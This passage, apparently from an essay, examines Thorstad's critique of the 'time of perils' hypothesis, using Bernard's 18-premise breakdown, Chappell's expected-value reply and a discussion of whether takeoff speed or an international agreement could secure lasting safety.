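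In the singularity paper, Thorstad doubts that a singleton will emerge. If one did and it were benevolent, it would be the entity in the footnote that might end the time of perils. Anyone who finds the singularity paper persuasive should therefore lower their probability both that AI seizes the world and that AI makes it safe.

The second change can matter much more than the first. Suppose a forecaster puts this century's risk at 20% whether or not an explosion happens. The forecaster sees a 50% chance that risk will fall to 0.1% per century after two perilous centuries, and otherwise expects it to stay at 20% per century forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 8.1v. If doubts about superintelligence lower the 50% to 5%, that value drops by almost nine tenths, to about 0.9v, even though the estimate of this century's risk is unchanged.

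### Eighteen premises

Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, tried to list everything that the AI version of the argument assumes. Bernard wrote the report for Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares ways of doing good. It divides the argument into four broad claims and then into 18 premises:

- Existential risk is high now, mainly because of AI. The first five premises follow Carlsmith's argument. The sixth is that other dangers are serious but will not destroy humanity before aligned AI arrives.
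- Aligned AI will make the risk very low and keep it there. It must be able to solve the other dangers and stop misaligned AI, and it must stay aligned indefinitely. Bad actors must never control it, and no unforeseen danger can be beyond it.
- The future will be large and good. This includes premises about the lives of people, animals and digital minds, and about not meeting aliens.
- Morality gives great weight to that future, by adding up the value of all lives and hardly discounting those that come later.

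Bernard thinks it reasonable to give the conclusion a low probability. Anyone who relied on this argument alone would have to act on a probability below 1%. For illustration, Bernard calculates that if all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the conclusion would have a probability of about 0.0004%. The next table extends the calculation and compares it with one that uses only the four broad claims.

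| Probability of each claim | All 4 true | All 18 true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 0.0004% |
| 75% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 66% | 15% |

The result depends so heavily on how finely one divides the argument that it can't support any particular figure. Bernard warns readers not to take the numbers seriously, partly because the premises are correlated. For example, an AI system that could prevent engineered pandemics would also be more likely to be able to stop a misaligned rival. Some premises may also be unnecessary. One reader pointed out that the argument would still work if other existential risks were negligible, and Bernard agreed.

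The list is more useful for finding the weak points. In reply to another reader, Bernard said that the claims that aligned AI would greatly reduce other risks and stay aligned almost indefinitely felt the most fragile. The least plausible premise was that there would be no unknown dangers. Only some of these doubts concern how much AI's abilities grow. A superintelligence could have the ability to prevent every pandemic and still fail to keep the world safe because its owners used it to dominate everyone else or its goals drifted over thousands of years.

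### Whether a small probability is enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that the hypothesis need not be probable. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a post on Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, quotes Chappell's claim that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. To rule out high expected stakes, a critic would have to show that the favourable scenario is "vanishingly" unlikely.

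On the figures used so far, a 1% chance that the time of perils hypothesis is true adds little to the value of the cut. A 1% chance of two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, with a constant 20% otherwise, makes the cut worth about 0.26v instead of 0.1v. But Chappell can appeal to a much lower later risk. If that risk is one in a million per century, the cut is worth about 16,000v when the hypothesis is true, and a 1% chance of that is worth 160v. Growth in the value of each century could raise this figure much further.

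Thorstad objects that this reply does not directly answer the complaint that the hypothesis is implausible and short of evidence. A critic may think 1% is far too high a probability for the risk staying at one in a million for a very long time. Whether small probabilities are enough depends on how quickly they shrink as the predicted future gets safer. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a later risk of 0.1%, a 1% chance to 0.01%, and a 0.1% chance to 0.001%. Each possibility then adds about 1.6v, because the value grows tenfold at each step while the probability falls tenfold. The safest futures dominate the total if the probabilities shrink more slowly than that, and add little to it if they shrink faster.

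Chappell is right that showing a hypothesis is probably false does not settle an expected value. There is also no obvious reason why the probability of reaching lower levels of risk should shrink as fast as the value of the future grows. A civilisation with the means to cut its risk to 0.01% may well be able to use them to cut it further. However, the calculation must also include unlikely but very bad futures, such as one where a stable AI-run order keeps vast numbers of digital minds in misery. Those futures reduce the expected value of survival, and they may need the same lasting stability as the good ones.

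People buy insurance against events less likely than 1%, but many would refuse to let a one-in-a-trillion chance override everything else, however large the payoff. Thorstad recommends low credence in the singularity hypothesis, but this could easily leave aligned superintelligence with a probability of several per cent. That may be enough to act on for someone who maximises expected value.

### Whether lasting safety needs an intelligence explosion

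The speed of the takeoff makes little direct difference to these values. If AI ends the perilous period after one century instead of two, the value of the cut rises from 16v to 20v. Each extra century at 20% risk multiplies the value of reaching safety by 0.8, so a takeoff that lasts a hundred years longer than expected reduces that value by only a fifth. Diminishing returns that stretch a thousandfold improvement in software from six years to twenty would barely change it. They would matter if they delayed sufficiently capable AI by a thousand years, or if progress stopped before reaching it.

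Speed could still matter indirectly, by affecting who controls the AI. A fast takeoff might give one project enough power to stop everyone else from building dangerous technology. A slow one would probably leave several powers that had to agree on limits, but would also give people more time to get alignment right. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving a fast takeoff and, if it survives, a 90% chance of lasting safety, while the chances for a slow takeoff are 80% and 60%. The overall chance of lasting safety is then 45% with a fast takeoff and 48% with a slow one. Different guesses could reverse the order, but the example shows that a fast takeoff can raise the chance of lasting safety after survival without raising the overall chance.

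It is also doubtful that safety requires AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Natural risks are already about as low as the last row of Thorstad's table requires, so AI would not have to prevent every supervolcanic eruption. Detecting new diseases, filtering air and inspecting laboratories would take much reliable work, which large numbers of roughly human-level systems might do. Superintelligence would help most against dangers that nobody has thought of yet and against misaligned AI far beyond human level, but it could also create some of those dangers. Bernard notes that even aligned AI might raise existential risk if it advanced fields such as bioengineering faster than people learned to manage them.

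Making a system that lasts may be harder than making one that is intelligent enough. At an existential risk of 0.1% per century, civilisation would last about 100,000 years on average. Whatever kept the risk that low would have to work for a similar time, through changes of government, wars and new inventions. AI might have an advantage over human institutions here, because people could store exact copies of a system's goals and check later versions against them. That advantage depends on solving alignment well enough to know which goals to copy, but not on rapid growth in intelligence.

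Institutions without advanced AI face this requirement too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that governments jointly delay superintelligence, because developers who worry about the danger face a collective action problem. Such an agreement could lower the risk this century, but it would have to be extremely stable to end the time of perils by itself. If each failure carried a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, keeping the risk from AI at 0.1% per century would allow only about one failure every 200 centuries. Few human institutions have lasted even twenty centuries. The agreement would also do nothing about engineered diseases.

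A temporary agreement could still be very valuable as a step towards something more durable. Fifty years of slower progress might let researchers learn to align AI, or let governments build better defences against disease and ways to check that rivals keep their promises. This route to safety doesn't require a fast takeoff or a singleton, and it might not require superintelligence. But people would have to use the time well, and hoping that they will is similar to the hope for growing wisdom that Thorstad found too vague to rely on.
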